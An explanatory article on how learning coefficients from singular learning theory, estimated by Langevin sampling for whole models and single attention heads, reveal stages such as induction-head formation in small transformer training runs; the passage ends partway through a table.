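# Whole-model and head-level signals of transitions in transformer training

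## Attention heads, learning coefficients and stage boundaries

A transformer is the neural network behind most current language models. Training adjusts its weights in many thousands of small steps, and researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the process. Comparing checkpoints shows that individual parts of the network develop particular functions at particular times. Some of these changes are visible in measurements of the whole network, such as its average prediction error, while others appear only in measurements of one component or one kind of text. Research on these changes draws on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a network performs, and on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour.

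### Next-token loss

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability on the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives about 0.69 and 1/100 about 4.6, in the natural-logarithm units called nats. Training lowers the mean of these losses. For n sequences of K tokens and weights w, the mean is

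ℓ(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/(K−1)) Σₖ log p_w(tₖ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₖ)

with i running over sequences and k over positions. Every position counts equally. If a model improves by a full nat on one token in a thousand and stays the same elsewhere, the mean falls by 0.001.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the description of transformers that most later work on heads uses. The model turns each token into a vector. Each layer computes an output from that vector and adds it back, so the vector at each position is the sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far. This sum is called the residual stream. A last step converts it into next-token probabilities. A later layer can use an earlier layer's output only through the residual stream.

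An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head moves information between positions. At position i its output is

h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position j, and the attention weights Aᵢⱼ are positive numbers that sum to one over the current and earlier positions. The head computes these weights by matching a "query" vector from position i against a "key" vector from each position j. Two of the head's weight matrices therefore settle where information comes from, and the other two, W_V and W_O, settle what arrives. The outputs of all heads in a layer simply add. Since a head works with perhaps 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or thousands, two heads can use separate parts of the stream and leave each other alone. They can also become dependent, when a head in a later layer picks up what an earlier one wrote.

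Ordinary transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Much of the work on how attention heads develop omits the MLP layers, because small attention-only models are easier to analyze.

Such a model's abilities depend on its depth. With no attention layers, it can at best do bigram prediction, guessing the next token from the current one alone. One layer adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which a head attends from the current token B to some earlier token A and raises the probability that C comes next. With two layers, heads can combine, and the most studied combination is the induction circuit.

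If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each name as one token, two attention heads can together predict the second "Lovelace". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Lovelace" to the "Ada" before it and writes information about "Ada" into the residual stream at the position of "Lovelace". In the second layer, an induction head at the later "Ada" attends to "Lovelace", because the key there carries the information "preceded by Ada", and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

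One ordinary head could not do this alone, because its attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares, and the token before "Lovelace" is not one of them. To test this explanation, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, changed the architecture so that each head could blend every token's key with the key of the token before it, which supplies the missing information directly. One-layer models, which otherwise barely developed in-context learning (the ability to predict better from a longer context), then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than they did without the change.

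Researchers identify previous-token heads and induction heads using synthetic text. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a previous-token score by generating 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and averaging the attention a head at the last token gives to the token before it. For induction heads, Olsson and colleagues use a prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head processing repeated random tokens attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. Having memorized common phrases does not help a head score well on random tokens.

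Most heads are of this memorizing kind, called multigram heads, at least in the small two-layer model that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) examined in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. A multigram is a common token sequence, usually three or four tokens long and sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from" or an opening bracket with its closing partner. To classify a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over the data (a form of ablation), collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked which pattern explained the largest share of them. Of the model's 16 heads, eleven were multigram heads, two were previous-token heads, two were induction heads, and one was a current-token head, which attends almost entirely to its own position.

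This last group is partly a leftover category. A head's label comes from the pattern that explains the most of its tokens, even if that is fewer than half, though Wang and colleagues also inspected the results by hand. The labels describe heads at the end of training. One first-layer head ends up helping to match brackets, but earlier in training it handled fragments of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient".

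### The learning coefficient

The loss measures how well a model predicts, while the learning coefficient measures how many weight settings near the current one predict almost equally well.

Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, a point from which no small change of the weights brings an improvement. Fix a small ball around w*, choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in the ball whose loss exceeds ℓ(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε). Building on Watanabe's theory, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ by the speed of that shrinkage:

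V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)  as ε → 0

Here c is a positive constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1, as in all the examples that follow, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. Halving the tolerance then multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the error. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly and that there are many ways to change the weights without changing the loss, which is called degeneracy.

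Three losses with two weights each, all with their minimum at the origin, show how the exponent arises.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area, πε, is proportional to ε¹, so λ = 1.

For w₁² + 0·w₂², the weight w₂ has no effect, so it may take any value in the neighbourhood. The weight w₁ has to stay within √ε of zero. If the neighbourhood is a square from −1 to 1 in each direction, the low-loss region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2.

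For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, we can write each weight as ε^(1/4) times a new variable, which removes ε from the condition. Each weight contributes a factor of ε^(1/4) to the area, so the area is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ is again 1/2, although both weights now affect the loss.

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, as here, a quadratic term contributes 1/2 to λ, a quartic term 1/4 and an unused weight nothing. A λ of 1/2 can therefore come from one quadratic weight and one unused weight, or from two quartic weights, which matter only weakly near the minimum. If all d weights of a model enter quadratically, λ equals d/2. Statisticians call a model regular when this holds everywhere, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that the data distribution does not affect λ for such a model. Neural networks are singular, so their λ can be below d/2 and depends on the data,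 which gives researchers a reason to measure it separately on, for example, code and ordinary prose.

Increasing the curvature can leave λ unchanged. Replacing w₁² + w₂² with 100w₁² + w₂² turns the disc into an ellipse a tenth as wide, with area πε/10. The area is ten times smaller at every tolerance, but halving the tolerance still halves it, so the factor of ten changes only the constant c and λ stays at 1. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against thinking of the coefficient as the broadness of a basin.

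The usual measures of curvature come from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives ∂²ℓ/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along every weight. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Evaluated at the origin, these quantities order the examples quite differently from the coefficient:

| Loss | Low-loss area V(ε) | Learning coefficient | Hessian trace | Largest eigenvalue |
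|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 100w₁² + w₂² | πε/10 | 1 | 202 | 200 |
| w₁² + 0·w₂² | 4√ε | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | about 3.7√ε | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The Hessian can also be the same for functions with different learning coefficients. At the origin, it is zero for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, whose learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. During training, a curvature curve can therefore change direction where a learning coefficient curve does not, and vice versa.

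All of this assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, which they rarely are in the middle of training. In practice, researchers estimate the learning coefficient by sampling weights near a checkpoint and averaging the rise in loss. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training this way, but left open why the method works so far from a minimum.

### From a curve to stage boundaries

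Estimating the learning coefficient at every checkpoint gives a curve over training. To divide this curve into stages, Hoogland and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points, and compute the slope of the fitted curve against the logarithm of the training step. They use the logarithm because both the loss and the coefficient change more slowly as training goes on. They place a stage boundary at each checkpoint where the slope is zero.

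Boundaries at peaks and troughs are easy to find because the slope crosses zero there. But a curve can also rise, level off and rise again without its slope reaching zero. To catch these plateaus, the researchers set a tolerance and accept a plateau if its absolute slope falls below it. They also require the slope to be smaller there than at neighbouring checkpoints, since otherwise a single plateau would produce several adjacent boundaries. They say the outcome depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the choice between t and log t. On a given smooth curve, choosing t or log t doesn't change where the peaks and troughs are, because the slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so both are zero at the same steps. The choice can, however, determine whether a shallow plateau counts.

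The idea of using plateaus to separate stages comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes how probable each region of weights is after n data points. Watanabe's formula gives each region a free energy of roughly nℓ + λ log n, where ℓ is the loss and λ is the learning coefficient, and most of the probability sits in the region with the lowest free energy. With few data, a region with a low coefficient can be the most probable despite a higher loss. As n grows, the loss term dominates, and the probability can shift abruptly to a region with lower loss and a higher coefficient. Plateaus would be the intervals between such shifts. However, gradient-based training is not Bayesian updating, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the connection as an analogy that nobody has yet worked out. Stronger support for their boundaries comes from the finding that most of the resulting stages coincide with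 changes they identified independently in the model's behaviour or structure.

### Three possible outcomes

The same kind of curve can be drawn for a single head, and it will have its own peaks and troughs. If one head's curve reaches a peak or trough at step 12,000, what happens to the whole-model curve at that step?

A change in a few components may also coincide with a stage boundary in a whole-model signal. The best-known example of such a change appearing in a whole-model signal is the formation of induction heads. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The training loss has a bump in the same window, the only place where the curve is not convex. They took the visible bump as a sign that the change was widespread, and said that many other behaviours of interest, such as the emergence of arithmetic, would be microscopic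 on the loss curve.

The whole-model curve may instead only bend. Imagine a total of ten components, each rising by one unit per unit of log time, until one of them turns and starts to fall at the same rate. The slope of the total drops from 10 to 8. A careful observer might notice the bend, but a rule that looks for slopes near zero yields no boundary. (The coefficients of heads do not simply add up to the coefficient of the model, because heads interact, so this is only a caricature.)

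A change may also leave no detectable trace in the whole-model coefficient, because its effect is smaller than the noise in the estimates or because something else in the network changes the coefficient in the opposite direction at the same time. Hoogland and colleagues expect that only "macroscopic" developments will stand out between plateaus of the coefficient. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) similarly reports that a model improves abruptly many times, but that averaging the loss over all the data hides most of these improvements.

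The difference between these outcomes matters in practice because nobody inspects every checkpoint in detail. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of how linguistic features emerge during training, chose its checkpoints by tracking accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints, and looking for transitions in both. In Pythia-1B, an openly available model with a billion parameters, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The researchers then studied the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens in detail. That choice is sensible for studying agreement, but neither measurement tracks individual heads. If a head gained a new function at 20 billion tokens and lost it by 200 billion, both changes would fall between the last two checkpoints.

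Timing also matters to people who want to intervene in training. *Hidden Breakthroughs* cites earlier findings that noisy data or a change of optimizer during a transition can markedly reduce a model's later performance, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) argues that knowing when induction heads form matters for choosing training data. An analysis of the finished model cannot recover this history. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not whether the formation of the circuit caused the ability to develop.

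## How a learning coefficient is restricted to one head or one kind of data

The learning coefficient depends on which weights may vary and which data we use to compute the loss. A whole-model curve lets all the weights vary and uses the training distribution. To follow a single head, Wang and colleagues let only that head's weights vary and freeze the others at their checkpoint values. To find out how much the head matters for one kind of data, such as program code, they compute the loss on that data. They call the results "refined" learning coefficients. The definition is unchanged, but it is easy to misjudge how these values relate to the whole-model value.

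### Choosing the weights and the data

Let v stand for the weights of the chosen component and u for all the others. The space of all weights W is then a product U × V, and a checkpoint w* is a pair (u*, v*). Let q′ be the chosen data distribution and ℓ′ the mean next-token loss on it. With u held at u*, the loss ℓ′(u*, v) depends on v alone. The restricted volume covers the settings of v, in a small neighbourhood of v*, whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's:

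vol(ε) = volume of { v near v* : |ℓ′(u*, v) − ℓ′(u*, v*)| < ε }

The restricted coefficient measures how fast this volume shrinks:

λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ]  as ε → 0

The value is again a number of extra bits, now those needed to specify v alone with half the error.

The learning coefficient is weight-restricted when V is one head and q′ is the training distribution, and data-restricted when V contains all the weights and only the data change. Both restrictions can apply at once. Wang and colleagues interpret the weight-restricted coefficient as the amount of information a head holds about all the patterns in the training text. Adding a data restriction narrows this to the patterns that occur in q′.

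The model's residual stream has 256 dimensions, and each layer has eight heads. If the heads divide the stream evenly, as is usual, each works with 32 dimensions, and its four matrices hold 4 × 256 × 32 = 32,768 weights, about one per cent of the model's 3 million. All 16 heads together have roughly half a million. Most of the remaining weights convert the 5,000 possible tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end. The whole-model coefficient therefore covers many weights that belong to no head.

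The data distribution can also be defined using another model's predictions. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the true next tokens with the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer. The loss at each position was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the predictions of the one-layer and two-layer models. A one-layer model can predict simple multigrams but has no induction circuit. The loss is therefore lower when the two models agree on simple multigrams, and the coefficient measures how much a given head's weights are tied to them.

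The definition requires that no setting of v near v* has a lower loss than v*, and this may not hold when the data changes. Training pushes the weights towards a minimum of the loss on the training mixture, which need not be a minimum of the loss on code alone. For example, a small change to a head might improve the model's predictions on code but worsen them on other data. The exact data-restricted coefficient is then undefined at the checkpoint, although the estimator still returns a number.

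### Estimating the restricted coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in 32,768 dimensions directly. The estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced for whole models, instead perturbs the free weights at random and records how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ ( E[ℓ′ₙ(u*, v)] − ℓ′ₙ(u*, v*) )

Here ℓ′ₙ is the loss on n samples from q′, and E is an average over settings of v drawn from the distribution

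p(v) ∝ exp( −nβ ℓ′ₙ(u*, v) − (γ/2) ‖v − v*‖² )

Statisticians call this a localized posterior. The first term in the exponent favours settings with a low loss, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly. Because β always appears multiplied by n, only the product nβ matters. The second term keeps v close to the checkpoint, and the localization strength γ controls how close.

It may seem odd that an average rise in loss should yield the exponent of a volume. To see why it does, we can leave out the γ term and suppose that vol(ε) is exactly proportional to ε^λ. The settings whose excess loss lies between x and x + dx then have a volume proportional to x^(λ−1) dx, and the chance of drawing one of them is proportional to

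x^(λ−1) e^(−nβx) dx

The rise in loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. For one quadratic weight, for example, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2.

Wang and colleagues compare the procedure to an ablation that makes small changes to a head's weights instead of replacing its output. The size and direction of these changes are typical of the localized posterior.

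The formula has a firmer basis in theory than the comparison suggests, but the support is incomplete. Watanabe had shown that, over the whole weight space, the average loss at β = 1/log n approximates the free energy, which can be used to find the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues needed a local version, and since sampling inside a small ball is hard, they replaced the ball with the γ term. They argue that Watanabe's proof extends to this version. Their experiments support the claim that it gives the same coefficient as the ball, but this is a conjecture.

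To draw the weights, these researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which amounts to gradient descent with added noise. With a step size η and a small batch of m samples, each step is

Δv = −(η/2) [ nβ ∇ᵥ ℓ′ₘ(u*, v) + γ (v − v*) ] + N(0, η)

where N(0, η) is Gaussian noise with variance η in every direction. The gradient pulls v towards lower loss, the γ term pulls it back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps it moving. For a whole model, the same formula applies to all of w. To restrict it, Wang and colleagues project every step onto V, which means that they set the part of the step that would change u to zero. They take the batches from q′, both for the gradients and for the average loss.

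To make one estimate, the researchers load a checkpoint and choose a head. They run a chain of a few hundred noisy steps from v*, changing only this head's weights. Each step already requires the loss on a batch, so the earlier papers average these batch losses over the steps and over several independent chains instead of evaluating the full data set. The researchers then subtract the loss at the checkpoint from this average and multiply the difference by nβ. Repeating this for every head and every checkpoint produces a curve for each head.

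*From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for local samplers, mentions two other uses of the same kind of sampling. Interpretability researchers use it to estimate local quantities besides the learning coefficient, and some methods sample around a trained network to judge how uncertain its predictions are.

### Settings and cost

For their restricted estimates, Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30, γ to 200 and the step size to 0.001. They ran four chains of 200 draws each and discarded no early draws. Hoogland and colleagues had used somewhat different values to estimate the whole-model coefficient of the same two-layer transformer. Both sets of values differ greatly from those Lau and colleagues used to test the estimator on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with known exact coefficients.

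| | Deep linear networks | Two-layer transformer, all weights | Two-layer transformer, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| nβ | about 8,700 to 72,000 | 21.7 | 30 |
| Localization strength γ | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Step size | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sampling steps | 10,000 to 50,000 | 20 chains of 200 | 4 chains of 200 |

On the linear networks, the estimates followed the exact values for models of up to 100 million weights. That is good evidence for the estimator, but not for the absolute values it gives for attention heads, where nβ is hundreds of times lower and γ is 200 times higher. More modestly, Wang and colleagues believe that a head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true coefficient.

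Hoogland and colleagues kept nβ low by setting it to m/log m, where m is the batch size, which gives 21.7 for batches of 100. Under the standard rule, β = 1/log n, nβ grows almost in proportion to the number of samples, n. They explain that the step size must then shrink to keep the sampler stable, and the injected noise eventually becomes too weak relative to the gradient. The sampler would then need larger batches and longer chains.

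Their rule of thumb for γ is to use the smallest value that keeps the chains from moving to nearby weights with lower loss. Such weights are easy to find partway through training because the model is still improving, and a chain that reaches them can make the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, and warn that a very large γ can outweigh the gradient of the loss.

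A strong pull toward the checkpoint makes it less risky to keep the early draws. At γ = 200 and a step size of 0.001, the γ term alone removes ηγ/2, or a tenth, of the chain's displacement from the checkpoint at each step. On a quadratic loss, a chain that starts at the checkpoint therefore reaches its typical distance from it within about 20 steps, and including those steps lowers a 200-step average by less than three per cent. For the linear networks, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain.

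Each step of an estimate takes roughly as much compute as a training step. A restricted estimate takes 800 steps, so covering all 16 heads takes 12,800 steps per checkpoint. If the batches are the same size, four checkpoints take about as much compute as the original training run of 50,000 steps. Freezing most of the weights saves little compute because every step still requires the loss of the complete model. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor to compute the whole-model curve of the two-layer transformer. They reduced additional runs to about two hours each on Google's TPU chips by using fewer chains. An estimate also needs a modest amount of extra memory for one more copy of the weights, which records where the chain started.

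Hoogland and colleagues expect the number of draws to stay between about 100 and 10,000 regardless of model size. Lau and colleagues, however, found that larger linear networks needed smaller steps and therefore longer chains. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses a variant of the sampler that adapts the step size to each weight, which helps when some weights affect the loss far more steeply than others.

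### Why the parts need not add up to the whole

Adding up the coefficients of all the heads and comparing the total with the whole-model coefficient works only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve a single component. Losses with two weights, u and v, show what can happen otherwise. Each weight is free in turn while the other stays frozen.

| Loss and checkpoint | Only u free | Only v free | Sum of the parts | Both free |
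|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² at (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² at (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u²v² at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| u²v² at (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row the weights act independently, and the parts add up.

If the loss is (u + v)², freezing v at zero leaves u², which has a learning coefficient of 1/2. Freezing u at zero gives the same coefficient. When both weights are free, increasing u and decreasing v by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables doesn't change the coefficient, so we can use a = u + v and b = v as the new weights. The loss is then a², which doesn't depend on b, and the coefficient is again 1/2. Two heads in the same layer can be related in this way because their outputs add. If one writes more of something and the other writes correspondingly less, the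 sum stays the same. Each head then appears to be constrained on its own, although the constraint applies only to their sum.

For u²v² at the origin, freezing v at zero makes the loss zero for every u. The volume does not shrink at all as the tolerance falls, so the coefficient is 0, and likewise for v. With both weights free in a square from −1 to 1, the low-loss region is a cross with curved arms, and its area is

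4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The exponent of ε is 1/2, and the logarithm appears because the multiplicity m is 2 here. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) gives a general rule for products of powers. Under this rule, the learning coefficient, which geometers call the real log canonical threshold, is the smallest 1/Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the power of the i-th weight. Both powers here are 2, so the rule also gives 1/2.

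The last two rows describe the same loss at different checkpoints. If v moves from 0 to 1 during training while u stays at 0, the coefficient of u rises from 0 to 1/2, but the coefficient of the whole model is 1/2 at both checkpoints. So a head's curve can change because another head changed, even if the whole-model coefficient stays the same.

A part of a network can have a larger learning coefficient than the whole. For complex numbers, a theorem known as inversion of adjunction provides a kind of guarantee against this, but Jaudon shows with examples that it fails for real numbers, and network weights are real. The four-weight loss (x² + y² + z² − v)² shows the failure at the origin. With v frozen at zero, the loss is below ε inside a ball of radius ε^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), so the coefficient of the block (x, y, z) is 3/4. When v is free, it can compensate for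 any small change in the other three weights, so the low-loss region becomes a thin layer with thickness proportional to √ε, and the coefficient falls to 1/2.

These examples can all be worked out by hand, but not every polynomial can. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present an algorithm that finds the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables. They suggest using these values to calibrate Langevin sampling, which has no theoretical guarantee of convergence. The algorithm cannot handle real heads, which have thousands of weights.

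### Changes that need two components

Freezing the rest of the network also hides improvements that require two components to change together. The induction circuit is an example, because it works only with both its previous-token head and its induction head.

In a simplified example, let u be the strength with which the first head writes and v the strength with which the second reads, and let the loss be (1 − uv)². At u = v = 0 the loss is 1. Varying either u or v alone leaves it at 1, but raising both to 0.5 lowers it to about 0.56. A measurement restricted to either head would therefore show a flat loss and would not reveal the possible improvement. Once the circuit has formed, at u = v = 1, the loss resembles (u + v)², with u and v now measured as deviations from 1. Each head then has a coefficient of 1/2, and so does the pair, because stronger writing can make up for weaker reading.

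The remedy is to choose a larger block, since the definition allows V to include more than one head. Wang and colleagues also ran an estimate with both induction heads free at once. But someone first has to suspect that particular heads are connected, because checking every pair takes a lot of compute. The 16 heads form 120 pairs, so at 800 steps each, a single checkpoint would take 96,000 steps, nearly twice the length of the training run.

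### How rare data can vanish from an estimate

A head may matter a great deal for a kind of text that is rare in the data. In theory, this rarity does not lower the head's learning coefficient, but in practice the estimate can miss the head's importance for that text almost completely, as an invented example with a single weight u shows.

Suppose that u raises the loss by cu² on a fraction π of the data and has no effect on the rest. The mean loss then rises by πcu², so it stays within ε of the minimum as long as |u| < √(ε/(πc)). The length of this interval is proportional to √ε, so the exact coefficient is 1/2 for every π above zero, however small, and 0 when π = 0.

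For the estimate, we put the same loss into the localized posterior. It becomes a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(2nβcπ + γ). Multiplying this variance by πc gives the average rise in loss, and multiplying again by nβ gives

λ̂ = nβcπ / (2nβcπ + γ)

With c = 1000, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the results are:

| Fraction of data π | Exact coefficient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | about 0.50 |
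| 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.375 |
| 0.001 | 1/2 | about 0.115 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a head starts to use this weight for one token in a thousand, its exact coefficient rises by 0.5 and the estimate by less than a quarter of that. (These are exact averages over the localized posterior. An actual chain with a step size of 0.001 would overshoot somewhat at π = 0.01, and at π = 1 it would be unstable and need much smaller steps.)

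The signal disappears because, when nβcπ is small, the γ term keeps u so close to the checkpoint that the loss hardly rises. Raising nβ to 72,000, the value the standard rule gives for a million samples, would bring the second-to-last estimate back to 0.50, and lowering γ from 200 to 2 would bring it to 0.48. But raising nβ requires far smaller steps and longer chains, and lowering γ may let the chains escape. Small batches are also a problem. If one sequence in a thousand is of the rare kind, only about one in ten batches of 100 contains any such sequence, so the gradient from the rare data comes in occasional large bursts.

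Restricting the data avoids the trade-off. If q′ contains only the rare kind of text, π becomes 1 and the weight counts in full. This requires knowing which text to select, but a head may handle a pattern that nobody has thought to collect examples of.

Because c and π enter the formula only as a product, a steep effect on rare data gives the same estimate as a shallow effect on all data. At these settings, the estimate also depends on curvature, which the exact coefficient ignores. For a loss of w₁² on all the data, the estimate is 0.115, and for 100w₁² it is 0.48, while the exact coefficient is 1/2 for both. A rise in a head's curve can therefore mean that more of its weights have come into use, or that the loss has become more sensitive to weights already in use.

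Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have a higher coefficient on code than on the training distribution, since code is full of repeated variable names and syntax. But if code is part of the training mixture, and the checkpoint minimizes the loss both on code and on everything else, the exact coefficient on code cannot be higher than on the mixture. This is because any setting of the head's weights with a small excess loss on the mixture must also have a small excess loss on code. The estimates can still come out in the expected order, because induction patterns make up a larger share of code, so changing the head's weights raises the loss more there. A higher estimate on code is then evidence that code depends on the head more strongly than average training text does, even if the exact coefficient is no higher.

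## What whole-model loss and learning coefficient record in two training runs

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the test loss and the unrestricted learning coefficient of two small transformers throughout training. The first is the two-layer attention-only language model whose heads Wang and colleagues later measured separately. It has 3,355,016 weights, eight heads in each layer and a context of 1,024 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained the second transformer, which has about 50,000 weights and includes MLP layers, for 500,000 steps on small regression problems.

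### The language model

The coefficient curve divides the language run into five stages, which the researchers call LM1 to LM5.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in learning coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
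| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No new ability identified |

The last column is based on separate tests. For LM1, the researchers compared the model's predictions with bigram frequencies, which measure how often each token follows the current one in the training data. By the end of the stage, the predictions are about 0.3 nats from those frequencies, their closest point in training. The model then uses more of the context, and its predictions move away from the bigram frequencies.

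For LM2, the researchers took a list of common token sequences from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, built by merging frequent strings, while the small model's has 5,000. A string that is one token for GPT-2 but three for the small model is therefore probably a common three-token sequence. The researchers took 1,000 sequences of each length and compared the loss on their last tokens with the ordinary loss at the same position. The small model starts to improve sharply on these sequences at step 900.

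The model also starts to use word order around step 900. Setting the positional embedding (the learned vectors that mark each token's position) to zero makes no measurable difference to the loss before that step and raises it afterwards. By step 6,400, a single direction accounts for 94.2 per cent of the variance among these vectors, compared with about 61 per cent for a random walk. The vectors therefore lie almost along a line, which should make it easier for a head to attend to the last few tokens.

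In LM3, two first-layer heads begin to attend to the preceding token in random sequences. In LM4, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads begin to rise, and the in-context learning score (the mean loss at the 500th token minus that at the 50th) drops. On the opening page of the first Harry Potter novel, the model now predicts the tokens in "Dursley" better after the name has appeared.

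The coefficient's fall in LM3 has no good explanation. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanies the paper, describes a falling coefficient as a loose sign of compression, in which the model moves to a simpler algorithm that performs equally well, but calls the fall in LM3 mysterious. The loss keeps falling throughout the stage, so compression in this sense fits badly. The coefficient also falls between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison, and a noticeable bump in the loss follows, as happens after LM3 in the two-layer model. A one-layer model cannot build an induction circuit, so a falling coefficient followed by a bump is not a reliable sign that such a circuit is forming.

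At step 900, the one-layer model reaches its best match to bigram frequencies, begins to use position and improves on common sequences, as the two-layer model does. So the boundary at step 900 probably reflects abilities that do not depend on a second layer.

### The regression model

The regression problems are synthetic. Each context holds eight inputs, x₁ to x₈, of four random numbers each. The researchers draw a hidden vector t of four numbers for the context and compute each answer as

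yₖ = t · xₖ + noise

where the noise has variance 0.125. The model has to predict each answer from the pairs before it, and the loss is the mean squared error. Since t is zero on average, the best prediction with no earlier pair to learn from is zero. The expected squared error is then 4 + 0.125. With more pairs the model can work out t and do much better.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in learning coefficient | What changed |
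|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learns to predict zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learns to infer t from the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It specializes in typical inputs; many output weights go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Specialization continues; weights in earlier layers shrink too |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Convergence |

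Shortly after LR1, the average squared prediction reaches a minimum of about 0.1, below the variance of the noise. The model develops in-context learning during LR2, when more than four fifths of the total fall in loss occurs.

To study LR3 and LR4, the researchers tested the model on inputs of unusual size. Between about 75,000 and 130,000 steps, the model got worse on inputs with more than about three times the variance of the training inputs, while still improving on ordinary ones. The test loss cannot show this because inputs that large almost never occur in the training distribution.

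Some numbers in the table are less reliable than others. When the researchers repeated the coefficient estimates with different random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The fall of 44.1 in LR4 is much larger than that, but the rise of 3.56 in LR5 is smaller. The estimates in the language run also become noisy late in training, and LM5 might contain further stages, though the researchers draw no conclusions from that possibility.

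### Which boundaries are visible in the loss

Hoogland and colleagues report that two boundaries in the regression run, at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, are visible in the loss curve, unlike those of the language model. Dividing the changes by the number of times the step count doubles during each stage helps explain why. (LM1 and LR1 start at step zero, so they have no such rate.)

| Stage | Change in loss per doubling | Change in learning coefficient per doubling |
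|---|---|---|
| LM2 | −0.43 | +7.9 |
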